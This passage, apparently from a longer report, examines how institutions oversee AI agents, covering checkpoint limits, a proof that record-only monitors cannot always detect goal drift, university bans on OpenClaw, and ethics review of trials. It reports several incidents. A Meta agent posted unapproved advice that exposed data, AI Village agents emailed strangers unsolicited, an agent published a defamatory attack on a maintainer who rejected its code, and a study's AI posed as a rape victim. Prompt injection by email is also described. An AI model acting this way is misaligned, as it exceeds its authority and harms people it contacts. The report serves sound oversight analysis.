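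A checkpoint is a point in a task when someone or something compares the agent's work with information outside the agent's own record. According to *When Should Users Check?* (2025), most agents in 2025 had only one checkpoint, at the end of the task. In *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), Li, Liu and colleagues derive a limit on how long an agent should work between checkpoints.

Let p now be the lowest chance that the agent gets a step right, given that it got all the earlier steps in the stretch right. The chance that it gets two steps right is then at least p × p, and the chance that it gets m steps right is at least p^m. Suppose the institution wants this to be at least t:

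p^m ≥ t

Taking logarithms of both sides gives m × ln p ≥ ln t. Because p is below 1, ln p is negative, and dividing by it reverses the inequality:

m ≤ ln t / ln p

The greatest length is this number rounded down. With p = 0.95 and t = 0.5, the division gives −0.693 / −0.0513 = 13.5, so the agent may take up to 13 steps. With p = 0.99 and t = 0.9, it gives −0.1054 / −0.01005 = 10.5, so the agent may take up to 10 steps.

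| Chance of getting each step right | Longest stretch for t = 0.5 | Longest stretch for t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 13 | 2 |
| 0.99 | 68 | 10 |
| 0.999 | 692 | 105 |

The steps don't have to be independent for the formula to work, because p already takes the earlier steps into account. The formula does require each stretch to start from a correct state and p to hold in every situation the agent may meet. The institution also has to decide what counts as a step and use the same definition throughout. If a step is one cycle of drafting, checking and redrafting a letter, p is the chance that the final draft is right.

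In practice p is hard to establish. The office would need about 300 faultless steps to be confident that p is at least 0.99, by the same reasoning as for the rare bereavement requests. Small errors in the estimate also matter, because if p is really 0.98 rather than 0.99, the limit for t = 0.9 drops from 10 steps to 5.

### What repaired errors change

The value of p already accounts for errors that the agent repairs within a step. The agent may also repair an error several steps later, for example if it notices that a letter gives last year's deadline and corrects it before sending. The formula leaves out these later repairs, so the work may turn out right more often than p^m. A stretch longer than the limit may still succeed, but the guarantee no longer applies.

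Checkpoints placed after a fixed number of steps may not prevent errors that cannot be undone. If an agent's third step is to send medical evidence to an outside address, a checkpoint after the tenth step comes too late. Li and colleagues therefore call for a check before any serious irreversible action.

Errors can also be repaired at the checkpoint itself. Let q be the chance that the checkpoint corrects a flawed stretch, and suppose it never spoils a sound one. The chance that the work is right after the checkpoint is then at least

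p^m + (1 − p^m) × q

Li and colleagues give the example of a 100-step task in which each step has a 95% chance of being correct (p = 0.95), a checkpoint comes at least every 13 steps, and the reviewer corrects 99% of flawed stretches (q = 0.99). The chance that at least one of the eight checkpoints lets an error through is then at most 3.8%. But q = 0.99 is very generous. The experts in the teaching-video study caught only 44% of planted errors, and if the reviewer corrected flawed stretches at that rate, the limit would be about 92%. Those experts also objected to some correct ratings, which the model assumes reviewers never do.

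The same model gives a limit of only 1% for a single check after all 100 steps. The two figures aren't directly comparable because the 3.8% includes errors that are missed at one checkpoint and corrected later, and Li and colleagues say they can't show which schedule is better. The single check also has to correct 99% of flawed runs, each of which may contain many errors after 100 steps. The case for checking along the way therefore rests on irreversible actions and the difficulty of repairing a long run, neither of which the formula measures.

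### What the agent's record cannot show

Even a perfect reader of the agent's record may be unable to tell whether the agent has drifted, meaning that it is in effect pursuing a different goal from the one it was authorised to pursue. Li and colleagues prove this with two runs that leave the same record.

Suppose the university tells its agent to send medical evidence to the outside examiner, and the agent uses an address book entry called "outside examiner". In one run, the entry leads to the current examiner, and in the other, to a predecessor who left in June. Both runs produce the same record of the request, the message and the confirmation of delivery, but the agent has done what the university wanted only in the first run.

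A monitor that reads only the record receives the same input in both runs, so it must give the same answer for both. That answer is wrong for one of them, because drift occurred only in the second run. Adding monitors or using a more intelligent one doesn't help if they read the same record.

The proof assumes that both runs could happen, which an institution has to establish for its own system. The proof rules out a monitor that is always right, but one that is right most of the time can still be useful. Many questions can also be answered from the record, such as whether the agent granted six days when the limit was five.

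Li and colleagues prove separately that no program can determine, for every possible agent, whether that agent will ever drift. They construct an agent that runs a given computer program and switches to another goal if the program finishes. Predicting whether this agent keeps its goal requires predicting whether the program ever finishes, and Alan Turing showed that no method can do this for all programs. The result applies to predictions over an unlimited future, and to a class of agents that includes these constructed ones. Over a fixed number of steps, one can simulate such an agent and see whether it drifts.

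### Whether the missing information must come from a person

The proof about identical records shows that some information must come from outside the record, but it doesn't show that a person must supply it. A program could look up the examiner in the university's staff register and compare the addresses. Li and colleagues agree that institutions can automate such checks once they have a trustworthy source. They add that checkpoints can move further and further apart as agents become more reliable.

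The proof also applies to people, since an officer who reads only the agent's log can't tell the two runs apart. If the officer does better than software, that is because they can telephone the examiner, and a program with access to the right register might make the same check faster.

Li and colleagues nevertheless call human judgement an "ineliminable structural requirement" of AI systems that serve human purposes. Their claim also assumes that only people or institutions have the authority to set and revise the goals of such systems. This assumption resembles the earlier argument that an agent's good record doesn't entitle it to change its own aims. Neither proof can establish it, because it concerns who has the right to decide. They leave it to society to judge whether a particular authority is legitimate.

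Even with this premise, the claim requires less human involvement than it seems to. If the university's governors approved the agent's goals once and automated every later check, the authority would still trace back to them. The premise is a reason for the head of student services to sign the agenda and any change to it. But to justify putting an officer at each checkpoint, the university would need evidence that the officer corrects errors that a lookup in the register would miss.

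## Bans, exceptions and access limits on agents inside organisations

An institution can write an agenda for an agent it has set up itself. But staff and students can also install agents on their own and use their passwords to give these agents access to the institution's systems. Since early 2026, universities, companies and governments have responded with restrictions that range from outright bans to reminders that users are responsible for what their agents do.

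Many of these restrictions concern OpenClaw, an open-source agent by the Austrian developer Peter Steinberger, launched in November 2025. People install it on a computer and instruct it through messaging apps such as WhatsApp. It can read email, organise files, run commands and send messages without a person approving each step.

The Star's *China moves to curb use of OpenClaw AI at banks, state agencies* (2026) reports that security experts worry about OpenClaw because it has access to private data, reads material from strangers, and can send information out. An outsider could therefore hide instructions in an email and, if the agent follows them, receive the user's files. Researchers also found more than 820 malicious add-ons among about 10,700, according to a University of Nebraska Omaha page on how Nebraska could use OpenClaw.

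### Banning a program

Mid Sweden University's *Agentic AI browsers ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, and Dia are not permitted* (2026) bans three web browsers that can fill in forms, manage files and use websites by themselves. Each browser has the same access as its user, so a mistake or a successful attack can reach anything the user can open. A ban removes this risk without relying on the user to recognise a dangerous request. The university contacts anyone who uses one of the browsers anyway and makes them uninstall it, and they need explicit approval to use it again. However, uninstalling a browser doesn't recall messages it has already sent, and the university doesn't ask users in the notice to look for any.

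The ban extends to private devices, but it is unclear how far. The notice first mentions any private device connected to the university network, which would include a student's own laptop on the campus wifi. Later it mentions only private devices used for work through the university's network, cloud services or remote connections. If the first wording applies, the university is also regulating how students handle their personal email.

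The University of Helsinki (2026) banned OpenClaw on its centrally managed computers from 7 May. Anyone can copy and rename open-source software, so the ban also covers similar personal agents, such as IronClaw, ZeroClaw and Nanobot, whereas a ban on three named browsers would miss a fourth. But the notice doesn't cover private laptops, so a lecturer could run OpenClaw at home and connect it to a university mailbox without breaking this rule. The Chinese University of Hong Kong (CUHK, 2026) partly closes this gap by telling users not to install OpenClaw or its variants on any machine connected to the campus network. It also tells them not to process personal data with any agent.

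A ban on named programs also soon goes out of date. Mid Sweden University exempts AI services in which the user chooses what to enter and the service can't reach the browser or files. However, the University of Kansas's *AI Agents* notes that ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude now offer agent modes alongside ordinary chat. A single product can therefore have both allowed and forbidden modes, and a user may switch between them by changing a setting.

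The University of Helsinki cites security, data protection and ethics as reasons for its ban, but doesn't say what the ethical problem is. Better software could resolve a security objection without resolving an ethical one. Axios' *Welcome to the AI agent arms race* (2026) reports that Nvidia has released services meant to make OpenClaw more secure, but someone at Helsinki couldn't tell from the notice whether using them would resolve the university's objections.

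### Restrictions by governments and companies

According to anonymous sources cited by The Star, Chinese government agencies and state-owned enterprises, including the largest banks, received warnings in March 2026 not to install OpenClaw on office devices. The sources said some employees also had to keep it off personal phones that used the company's network, while other notices only required approval before use. Several organisations told staff to report existing installations for security checks.

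Local governments were meanwhile offering incentives to build on OpenClaw. Tom's Hardware's *China bans OpenClaw from government computers and issues security guidelines* describes a draft policy in Shenzhen's Longgang district that offered up to 2 million yuan (about $289,000) for developing OpenClaw applications. The Online Citizen's *China restricts OpenClaw AI on government devices amid security concerns* adds that districts in Shenzhen and Wuxi proposed free housing and rent-free offices for start-ups. The incentives are compatible with the ban, since a government may want a new industry without wanting its products on computers that hold state data.

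Seo (2026), in *AI Freely Controls Computers*, reports that the South Korean technology company Kakao restricted OpenClaw internally in February, as did Naver and Danggeun. Kakao confirmed that its restriction covers the internal network and work devices, but DigitalToday reports that the company lets customers connect OpenClaw to its calendar, maps and other services. A company's internal ban is therefore weak evidence that it considers a program too dangerous for anyone to use.

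OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026) also lists Meta among the companies that banned OpenClaw, but the entry is an AI-generated summary of press coverage and gives no details of the ban.

### Exceptions for research

A complete ban would also stop people who study how agents fail. The University of Helsinki therefore lets researchers apply to use OpenClaw for AI research, and the dean of the Faculty of Science decides on the applications. The agent must run in an isolated environment and use dedicated accounts with limited rights. It may process only open data or synthetic data, which is generated to resemble real data.

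Colorado State University also bans OpenClaw but allows exceptions, according to a summary of its advisory by Claw Times, an automated news site. The ban covers devices that the university owns or manages, and any use of OpenClaw to handle university information. The university advises anyone who has already connected it to a university account to withdraw its permissions and check sent emails, cloud storage and calendar entries for actions they didn't take. Researchers can apply to the IT help desk for an exception, stating the purpose, the sensitivity of the data, the safeguards they propose and how long they need it.

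Helsinki fixes the safeguards in advance, while Colorado State asks the researcher to propose them. Fixed safeguards are easier to check, but they rule out a project that needs confidential data, however careful the researcher is. Letting researchers propose their own can allow such a project, but it only works if the reviewer can tell good safeguards from bad ones.

Helsinki's exception is also narrow. It covers AI research, which excludes a historian who wants an agent to sort scanned letters and a student-support office that wants to try one on extension requests. Even if the office got permission, it could use only invented requests. Staff could use these to test whether the agent counts days correctly, but the requests would contain only problems the staff had thought of. They might not anticipate a real student attaching a photograph of a flooded kitchen, or mentioning a death in the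 last line of a message about something else.

Applying for exceptions takes time too, and the Helsinki notice gives no deadline for an answer and no way to appeal. The Boulder Faculty Assembly at the University of Colorado Boulder raises a similar concern about general computer security rules. In its *BFA Secure Computing Academic Freedom Final Report*, it objects that researchers would need an exception for any software the IT office considers non-compliant.

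### Approving particular tools

Some institutions tell people which agents they may use. The University of Kansas recommends Microsoft Copilot Studio, for which it has a licence, and asks staff to sign in with their university accounts. IT should first review custom agents for internal use and their connections to other companies' software. Using a licensed product lets the university settle by contract what happens to its data, and gives its IT staff a known product to examine.

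The University of Missouri System's *AI Agents* gives looser guidance. Staff and students shouldn't open Canvas, the university's online learning system, with an unapproved agent, partly because the agent could pick up restricted information such as a class list. They should consult the IT division before using an agent with a university account. Much of the rest is advice to teachers, whose students can now have an agent take an online quiz for them. Missouri suggests paper tests, work in class and short recordings of students explaining how they reached an answer.

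An institution's approval can cover one part of an agent and not another. University System of New Hampshire's *DeepThought*, a help page from July 2026, explains how to install OpenClaw and connect it to Claude models that the university provides. This setup determines which models receive the user's data, but the page sets no limits on which files OpenClaw may open or which messages it may send. The page also explains how to schedule tasks that run without the user present.

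An approved agent can also take actions that nobody approved. Mann's *Inside Meta, a Rogue AI Agent Triggers Security Alert* describes an incident in which a Meta engineer used an in-house agent, similar to OpenClaw, to analyse a technical question. Axios reports that the agent posted advice on an internal forum without an employee's approval. Another employee followed the advice, which gave staff access to sensitive company and customer data that they had no right to see. Meta confirmed the incident and said it had no evidence that anyone had looked at the data. A ban on outside software couldn't have prevented this, because the agent was Meta's own.

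Such incidents may be common. Campus Technology's *Survey* (2026) covers a Salt Security report in which half of companies confirmed that AI agents had taken unauthorised actions. Salt Security sells protection against such problems, so the figure warrants some caution.

### Separate accounts, machines and data

An agent working in someone's logged-in browser can do whatever that person can do, and the institution's records show its actions as theirs. An agent with its own account can reach only what administrators have opened to that account, and the records show which actions were the agent's. Wharton's *Agentic AI Guidelines*, from the business school of the University of Pennsylvania, therefore proposes forbidding agents to use a person's login session and having them connect through a channel that each system's owner has built for agents. Users should be able to limit what the agent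 may do and for how long, and to withdraw permission easily. Michael and Roesner's tests showed that commercial agents don't always allow this.

Institutions can also limit the damage an agent does by keeping it on a separate machine. UDN's *OpenClaw引資安疑慮 部分中國高校禁校內使用* reports that Zhuhai College of Science and Technology in China banned OpenClaw on campus in March 2026, while Jiangsu Normal University advised people to isolate it by running it on a cloud server or in a virtual machine, which is a simulated computer inside a real one. If the agent deletes every file it can find, the user's own files survive. But isolation protects only what the agent can't reach, so an agent in a virtual machine can still write to everyone in the address book if it has the password to a live mailbox.

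Wharton also limits agents according to how sensitive the data is, whether the university has a contract that protects it, and whether the service keeps copies.

| Agent service | Low-risk data | Moderate-risk data | Moderate-risk data with personal details or student records | High-risk data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary commercial service | Allowed | Prohibited | Prohibited | Prohibited |
| Service under a protective contract | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited for now | Prohibited |
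| Service under a protective contract that keeps no copies | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed | Prohibited |

If an agent service has kept a copy of a student's file, a university that deletes the file can't be sure it has removed the information. Wharton may relax the entry marked "for now" if the university turns out to have no duty to delete people's data on request. Under these rules, the student-support agent could read extension requests only through a service that keeps no copies. If the university classed doctors' notes as high-risk, the agent couldn't read them at all, and an officer would have to handle every request that included one.

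Data limits fail if only people enforce them, since a busy officer can paste a medical letter into any chat window. Wharton therefore wants controls in the systems that hold the data as well as rules for users. Some of its sensitive systems already require users to log in again on entry, so an agent can't get in through an open session unless the user helps. The school could also restrict student records to university computers that run only approved software.

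### Leaving responsibility with the user

The loosest arrangement lets people choose how to use an agent and holds them accountable for what it does. It doesn't directly prevent any action, but lecturers, for example, may take more care if they know that a grade wrongly changed by an agent will count as their own mistake.

This assumes that users can judge the risk. Wharton treats users as accountable for their agents' actions, but thinks a typical user, even with training, can't work out which controls are appropriate across several systems. It concludes that the school must provide an easily recognised, approved way of working. Until it does, users are accountable for choices that Wharton thinks they aren't equipped to make.

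The University of Kansas asks users to watch agents closely and stop them if they open unexpected sites, handle sensitive data or make unintended changes. It also warns that an agent can delete files or change grades before anyone can intervene. Even the developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed rarely watched their agents at work. Giving an agent an account with limited access protects better against fast mistakes than watching it does, though watching may catch slower ones.

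### The case against bans

In *What Does an OpenClaw Strategy Look Like for Higher Education?*, a post for Imperial College London, Cowell (2026) argues against banning agents. Cowell argues that students and researchers would still use agents under a ban, but without guidance. The institution would also lose expertise, as researchers would fall behind those at other universities and students would graduate without learning how agents fail. Cowell accepts that the security risks are real, and wants universities to offer isolated pilots and training and to set rules on what data agents may access, whom they may contact and who is accountable for them.

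Cowell claims that bans drive use elsewhere, citing Chinese copies of OpenClaw that appeared in the same week as the state restrictions. This is weak evidence. The Star reports that the Chinese company MiniMax had launched its own version in late February, before the notices went out. The notices also applied to state bodies and didn't stop companies from selling agents to the public. The copies show demand for agents, but not that bank employees disobeyed the restrictions.

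Rule-breaking is better documented for AI in general than for agents. *Detecting Shadow AI* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) cites a 2025 survey of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their organisation's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing their use. In *"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, some participants whose companies banned generative AI used it secretly because they feared falling behind without it. Three used it on their own laptops. One participant, to whom colleagues sometimes reported, had ignored their use of AI when it seemed responsible. These interviews show that a ban can disadvantage some employees much more than others, but blind workers may gain more from AI than most, so we can't infer how often other staff break bans.

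An older study, *Where there's a will there's a way* (2024), compared countries and found that scientists used ChatGPT more in those without legal access to it. A second comparison covered only Asian countries where English isn't an official language, since scientists there should have similar reasons to want help with writing. It still found no evidence that the restrictions had substantially reduced use. These findings may not apply to agents inside organisations, because a scientist who gets round a national restriction risks less than an employee who breaks an employer's rule, and a chatbot needs no access to the employer's systems.

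None of this research measures how many people install agents despite a ban, or how many would have done so without one. When the University of Helsinki published its notice, it reported no damage but had already found agents installed on its computers. People may have installed them before the ban began.

Hidden use alone also doesn't show that a ban does more harm than good. Suppose 100 people would use an agent if the university allowed it, and 40 would use it secretly under a ban. The ban increases the total harm only if each secret user causes more than 2.5 times as much harm as each open user would. They might, because they can't ask for advice or report a mistake. This invented example ignores the benefits that the other 60 people lose, but Cowell's argument needs an estimate of this kind, and Cowell doesn't give one.

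Enforcement is also difficult. Wharton thinks that agents are probably already using its systems and that it has no reliable way to detect them. Canale and Soulis conclude from their own tests that organisations can only partly detect unapproved agents. Closer monitoring also raises privacy concerns. The Boulder Faculty Assembly objected to security software that recorded the websites people visited, their searches and the files they opened, and sent these records to outside firms. A university that searched every computer for agents could learn a great deal about what its researchers read.

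Cowell's point about expertise is harder to test but directly relevant to oversight. An exception for AI researchers preserves knowledge in the computer science department, but the student-support officers who may one day have to oversee an agent learn nothing from it. They would learn more from a supervised trial in which they looked for mistakes in an agent's draft replies to old requests.

Restrictions that made sense in early 2026 may stay in place after the reasons for them are gone. The University of Nebraska Omaha lists security flaws that OpenClaw's developers have already fixed. Wharton recommends reviewing its approved way of working every quarter or year, and CUHK promises further guidance as needed. The notices from Mid Sweden University and the University of Helsinki give no date for reconsidering their bans.

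### Access rules and reserved decisions

Most of these rules cover which agent people use, where it runs and what it can read. They barely cover what it may decide. Suppose the university buys its student-support agent from an approved company, gives it its own account, and uses a service that keeps no copies of student records. The agent could meet every rule on tools, accounts and data and still refuse a bereaved student's request without an officer seeing it. Yet a lecturer who used OpenClaw on a work laptop to set a reminder would break Helsinki's ban.

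The University of Kansas comes closest to addressing particular kinds of decision. It warns that automating advising, admissions, grading, human resources or finance carries significant risk for the institution, and tells departments to seek a documented review through IT, security, compliance or research oversight before they start. These offices can judge whether an agent protects applicants' data, but they aren't the obvious ones to judge whether it should reject an applicant. The guidance doesn't reserve any of these decisions for a person.

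Wharton wants training to teach users to involve a person in any activity that may require judgement. It also says that letting the agent choose when to ask isn't sufficient oversight unless someone has explicitly accepted the risk, and that managers must give staff time to do the checking. This is sensible, but Wharton doesn't define judgement or give examples, so each user has to decide what requires it. Jiangsu Normal University is more specific. According to UDN, the university calls for a second confirmation or human approval before OpenClaw deletes files, sends data or changes system settings, though changing a student's mark may involve none of these.

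The notices are also written mainly for people who use agents. They give students, applicants and patients no way to find out whether an agent handled their case, or to complain if it did.

An institution could still use access limits to reserve decisions for people if it designed the limits around those decisions. The head of student services could ask IT staff to let the agent's account read requests, grant up to two days and save drafts, but not send a refusal or close a request. An officer would then have to act before any student received a refusal. This is more dependable than telling the agent to ask first, because it works even if the agent ignores its instructions or the developer changes the model. However, it doesn't ensure that the officer reads the student's letter before sending the agent's draft.

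## Reviewing trials of agents that affect other people

Access limits protect an institution's own systems and data, but they do much less for the people who receive an agent's messages or live with its decisions. To find out whether an agent works, an institution will at some point try it on some of these people. If the student-support office sends half of this term's extension requests to the agent and half to officers, then compares the appeals, it is running an experiment on its students. A student whose bereavement request goes to the agent bears the risk of the mistakes the trial is meant to find, and may never learn that there was a trial.

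### What reviewers ask

Universities and hospitals already review experiments on people. A research ethics committee, whose members don't work on the project, reads the plan before the study begins and asks for changes. Many committees can refuse permission. Their usual questions also suit trials of agents, and the answers depend on how an office runs its trial.

| Question | Agent drafts replies to last year's requests | Agent answers this term's requests |
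|---|---|---|
| What is the trial for? | Finding out how often the drafts differ from officers' decisions | Finding out whether appeals and complaints rise |
| Whom does it affect? | Past students, whose letters the agent reads | Current students, and the lecturers who mark their work |
| Do they consent? | The office may be unable to reach them, so it removes names first | The form offers a choice between the agent and an officer |
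| What can the office undo? | Almost everything, unless the developer keeps copies of the letters | A refusal, but not the week a student spent believing it |
| Who may stop it? | The project's leader | Any officer on duty, and someone outside the project |
| When does it end? | When the agent has drafted every reply | On a fixed date, or earlier if too many refusals are wrong |

Consent requires more than a tick box. If the agent answers in a minute and an officer takes four days, a student whose essay is due tomorrow has little choice but to use the agent. The office would have to make sure officers respond quickly enough that students can realistically refuse.

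The answer to the last question should be a number. Suppose an officer checks the agent's first 50 refusals and stops the trial at the third wrong one. If one in ten of the agent's refusals is wrong, this rule stops the trial about 89% of the time. If one in 50 is wrong, it does so only about 8% of the time. The office may prefer a number other than three, but it should decide before the trial, when nobody is attached to the results yet.

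### The University of Zurich experiment

In r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. From November 2024 to March 2025, University of Zurich researchers posted replies written by language models to find out whether AI could change people's minds. The Decoder reports 1,783 comments. In some, the AI posed as a rape victim, according to Administrata's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. Users didn't know they were arguing with AI, and the moderators learned of the experiment only after it was over. The moderators told the forum on 26 April 2025, and Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025) describes the criticism that followed.

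Ho (2025) reports that a faculty ethics committee had reviewed the forum experiment the year before, as one of four studies in a wider project on AI and political polarisation. The university told 404 Media, for *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, that the committee had warned the researchers this study would be "exceptionally challenging". According to Retraction Watch, the committee advised them to justify their approach better, inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules in full. The forum prohibited undisclosed AI comments, so the researchers couldn't follow its rules in full without the moderators' permission or a different design. They went ahead anyway, and the university said that the committee's decisions were not legally binding.

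The committee had therefore seen the main problems in advance, but it could not require the researchers to address them. The moderators also reported that the researchers later switched to arguments tailored to each user's likely age, sex and politics without consulting the committee again. If so, the committee had not reviewed the experiment the researchers ran. A committee needs to hear about such changes during a trial, and someone must be able to halt the trial until the committee has considered them.

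A researcher on the team checked each comment for harmful content before posting it, so the trial had a human in the loop for every action. This may have spared users some abusive text, but it did not address the lack of consent, because the person checking was also running the experiment. iAfrica reports that the researchers falsely told the models in their instructions that the users had consented.

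The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning and promised stricter review, but stood by its original approval. Live Science's *AI researchers ran a secret experiment on Reddit users* reports that Reddit banned the accounts and its chief legal officer announced legal action. The researchers decided not to publish, so other researchers have little chance of checking the draft's claim that the AI's comments were three to six times as persuasive as people's.

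### The AI Village emails

Sage, an American non-profit, runs the AI Village, where several agents share a group chat and pursue open-ended goals with their own computers and email accounts. Anyone can watch them. Tekofsky explains in *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?* that standard tests measure narrow skills in controlled settings, and that the project exists to find out what agents do outside those settings.

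On Christmas Day 2025, an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5, which had been given the goal of doing random acts of kindness, emailed a letter of thanks to Rob Pike, a co-creator of the programming language Go. Pike was furious. *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (Willison, 2025) reconstructs the episode from the public logs of the project that ran the agent. The agent found Pike's email address in a public record of code changes. Over about six minutes, it wrote the letter, sent it, and confirmed that the number of messages in its sent folder had gone from 58 to 59. Its routine for checking that an email had gone out was careful, but it had no step for finding out whether the recipient wanted it.

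The organisers had some warning, because in November they had written about a two-week period in which the agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists. Most of the emails contained errors, and most went to addresses that the agents had made up. Willison objects that the organisers' account concentrated on the errors, when the real problem was that the agents sent unsolicited email to strangers without anyone reviewing it first.

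After the complaints, the organisers changed the agents' instructions to forbid unsolicited email and messaged them to say the same. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, said the team should probably have done this when the agents began writing to charities. He thought the emails had probably wasted little of anyone's time, but acknowledged that recipients had reacted worse than the team predicted.

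The agents kept their email accounts because the organisers wanted to see them do real tasks, such as running a shop. Willison first thought that closing the accounts would be safer than an instruction, but then realised that an agent with a web browser could open a free account elsewhere. Removing a tool reliably limits an agent only if it has no other way to do the same thing. The project could have blocked other email services and held outgoing messages for a person to read. At 300 emails in two weeks, that person would have had about 21 a day to review. Approval fatigue might set in eventually, but a reviewer would need little attention to notice that the recipients were strangers.

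### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

Volunteers maintain Matplotlib, a free software library for drawing charts. On 10 February 2026, an OpenClaw agent calling itself MJ Rathbun submitted a small change to make some of the library's code run faster. Scott Shambaugh, one of the volunteers, rejected it because the project had reserved that task for human newcomers. The agent then researched Shambaugh and published a blog post accusing him of prejudice, insecurity and hypocrisy. Shambaugh says in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the post presented invented details as fact. The agent later apologised and continued submitting code to other projects.

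Matplotlib's rules on agents were changing around this time. An older version of its *Contributing guide* told people to be wary of posting AI-written comments and to make sure they understood their own changes, but it didn't mention agents. Shambaugh writes that by the time of the incident the project required a human in the loop who could show they understood any new code. On 23 February, Golin (2026) proposed that another project adopt Matplotlib's policy, and quoted it as strictly forbidding people to post AI-generated content through bots or agents. It is unclear whether that clause was already in force on 10 February. By June 2026, Matplotlib listed any direct interaction by outside agents as unacceptable and said it would close AI-generated submissions for beginners' tasks. The *AI Policy* of NumPy, a related project, also bars agents from submitting code on their own.

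Even the strictest of these rules could only have kept the agent's code out of the project. The agent published its attack on its own website, where the project had no authority.

The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. According to the operator's account, which Shambaugh reproduces, the operator neither ordered the attack nor read it before publication. When the agent reported comments on its work, the operator usually told it to reply without asking. Its personality file contained instructions to have strong opinions and not to back down. Shambaugh thinks there is a 75% chance that the agent wrote the post on its own, a 20% chance that the operator directed it, and a 5% chance that a person was pretending to be an agent.

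The operator ran the agent in a virtual machine with its own accounts, much as several universities recommend. This protected the operator's personal data but did not protect Shambaugh. The operator also switched between models from several companies, so no single company could see everything the agent was doing. Only the operator could easily stop the agent, and the operator left it running for six days after the attack. By asking who may stop the trial, an ethics committee would have found this weakness before the agent started.

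### Article 60 of the EU AI Act

European law has a set of conditions for trials of this general kind. Article 60 of the EU's AI Act lets developers test certain high-risk systems in real-world conditions before they put them on the market. WilmerHale's *Measures in Support of Innovation in the European Union's AI Act* (2024) lists education, employment and critical infrastructure among the fields it covers. The developer must write a testing plan and get approval from the national authority that supervises the market. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the developer may treat the plan as approved, unless national law rules this out. The main protections for the people in the test are these:

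- **Consent.** People must agree freely before the test starts, after learning what it is for and what inconvenience it may cause. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 61 Informed Consent to Participate in Testing in Real World Conditions* reproduces the detailed requirements. People may also withdraw at any time without giving a reason, and ask the developer to delete their data.
- **Time limit.** The test may last no longer than its purpose requires, and at most six months. The developer can extend it once, by up to six more months, after notifying the authority and explaining why.
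- **Qualified oversight.** The people who oversee the test must know the field and have the capacity, training and authority to do the job.
- **Reversible outputs.** It must be possible to reverse and disregard the system's predictions, recommendations and decisions.

Law enforcement tests don't require people's consent where asking for it might make the test impossible. These tests must not harm the people involved, and the developer must delete their data afterwards. Developers must also register tests, and Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 9 Information to be submitted upon the registration of high-risk AI* lists the details they must provide. A 2026 amendment, *Article 60a*, lets member states allow similar tests of AI in some products that have their own EU safety laws.

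The condition that outputs be reversible is hard to meet when an agent affects other people. The student-support office can reverse a refusal, but by then the student may have handed in unfinished work. Nobody can unsend a letter to Rob Pike, or restore the opinion that a Reddit user held before an invented story changed it. An agent that writes to people can meet the condition only if someone can stop its messages before they are sent.

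Article 60 probably wouldn't have applied to any of the three cases, because none involved testing a system in one of the Act's high-risk categories. Extension requests probably fall outside those categories too, since the education category covers things like admissions and marking. But an institution can adopt the four protections for a trial even when the law doesn't require them.

A developer can also test inside a regulatory sandbox, a programme supervised by a public authority and unrelated to the technical sandboxes that agents run in. The developer and the authority agree on a plan, and the authority gives guidance while the developer builds and tests the system. A developer who follows the plan and the guidance in good faith is protected from fines under the Act, but remains liable for damage to others. In some sandboxes, developers may use personal data collected for another purpose.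 WilmerHale notes that this use must not lead to decisions affecting the people concerned, so a university could not use that permission to decide real students' requests. The Act as passed in 2024 set 2 August 2026 as both the date Article 60 would apply and the deadline for every member state to have a sandbox. The EU has since amended the Act through the Digital Omnibus on AI, so a developer should check the amended timetable for both dates.

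### Trials that nobody reviews

Whether a trial gets reviewed often depends on what its organisers call it. The American rules for federally funded research define research as a systematic investigation designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. The student-support office probably needs ethics review if it wants to publish its comparison of agents and officers, but it may not need review if it only wants to improve its own service, though the students face the same risk. Article 60 has a similar gap. It covers developers testing systems that are not yet on the market, so a university that pilots an agent it has bought would fall outside it.

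Companies can run similar trials as product development. Willison compares the Zurich experiment with Meta's AI bots in Facebook groups, one of which claimed to have a gifted child with a disability in a New York school programme. An important difference is that Meta labelled the posts as coming from its AI. But parents looking for advice still received an invented experience, and Meta didn't need an ethics committee's permission to deploy the bots.

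Private individuals face even fewer checks. The matplotlib agent's operator called it an experiment, but answered to no institution. In *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*, the security expert Bruce Schneier reprints an email in which an agent described contacting 497 live sites for its "field research" on how online forums screen new members. Collecting public sign-up questions is fairly harmless, but the people who run those sites had no say in it.

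Agents can also run experiments on people. Tekofsky's *Research Robots* describes how the AI Village asked its agents to design, run and write up a study with human participants. According to AI Digest's *Design, run and write up a human subjects experiment*, a summary written by a language model, the agents collected 39 of the 126 responses they needed, then found that they had never built the differences between groups that the study was meant to compare. A reviewer who asked to see both versions of the survey would have found the mistake before 39 people gave up their time.

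An institution could close much of this gap by requiring review of any trial in which the agent can contact someone outside the project or change a decision about them, whether the organisers call it research, a pilot or a hobby. This rule would cover a lecturer's private agent if it used a university account, but not a stranger's agent on a home computer. People affected by that agent depend for protection on the platforms it uses, the rules of the communities it approaches, and the law on who is responsible for it.

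### Whether review is worth the delay

Review takes time, and delay can do harm. If the agent would wrongly refuse fewer students than tired officers do, every month of waiting for a committee means more wrong refusals. Committee members may also know little about agents and ask for changes that protect nobody. Some behaviour appears only when an agent deals with real people, as the AI Village's organisers argue. The Zurich researchers went further, claiming that the social importance of their question justified breaking the forum's rules.

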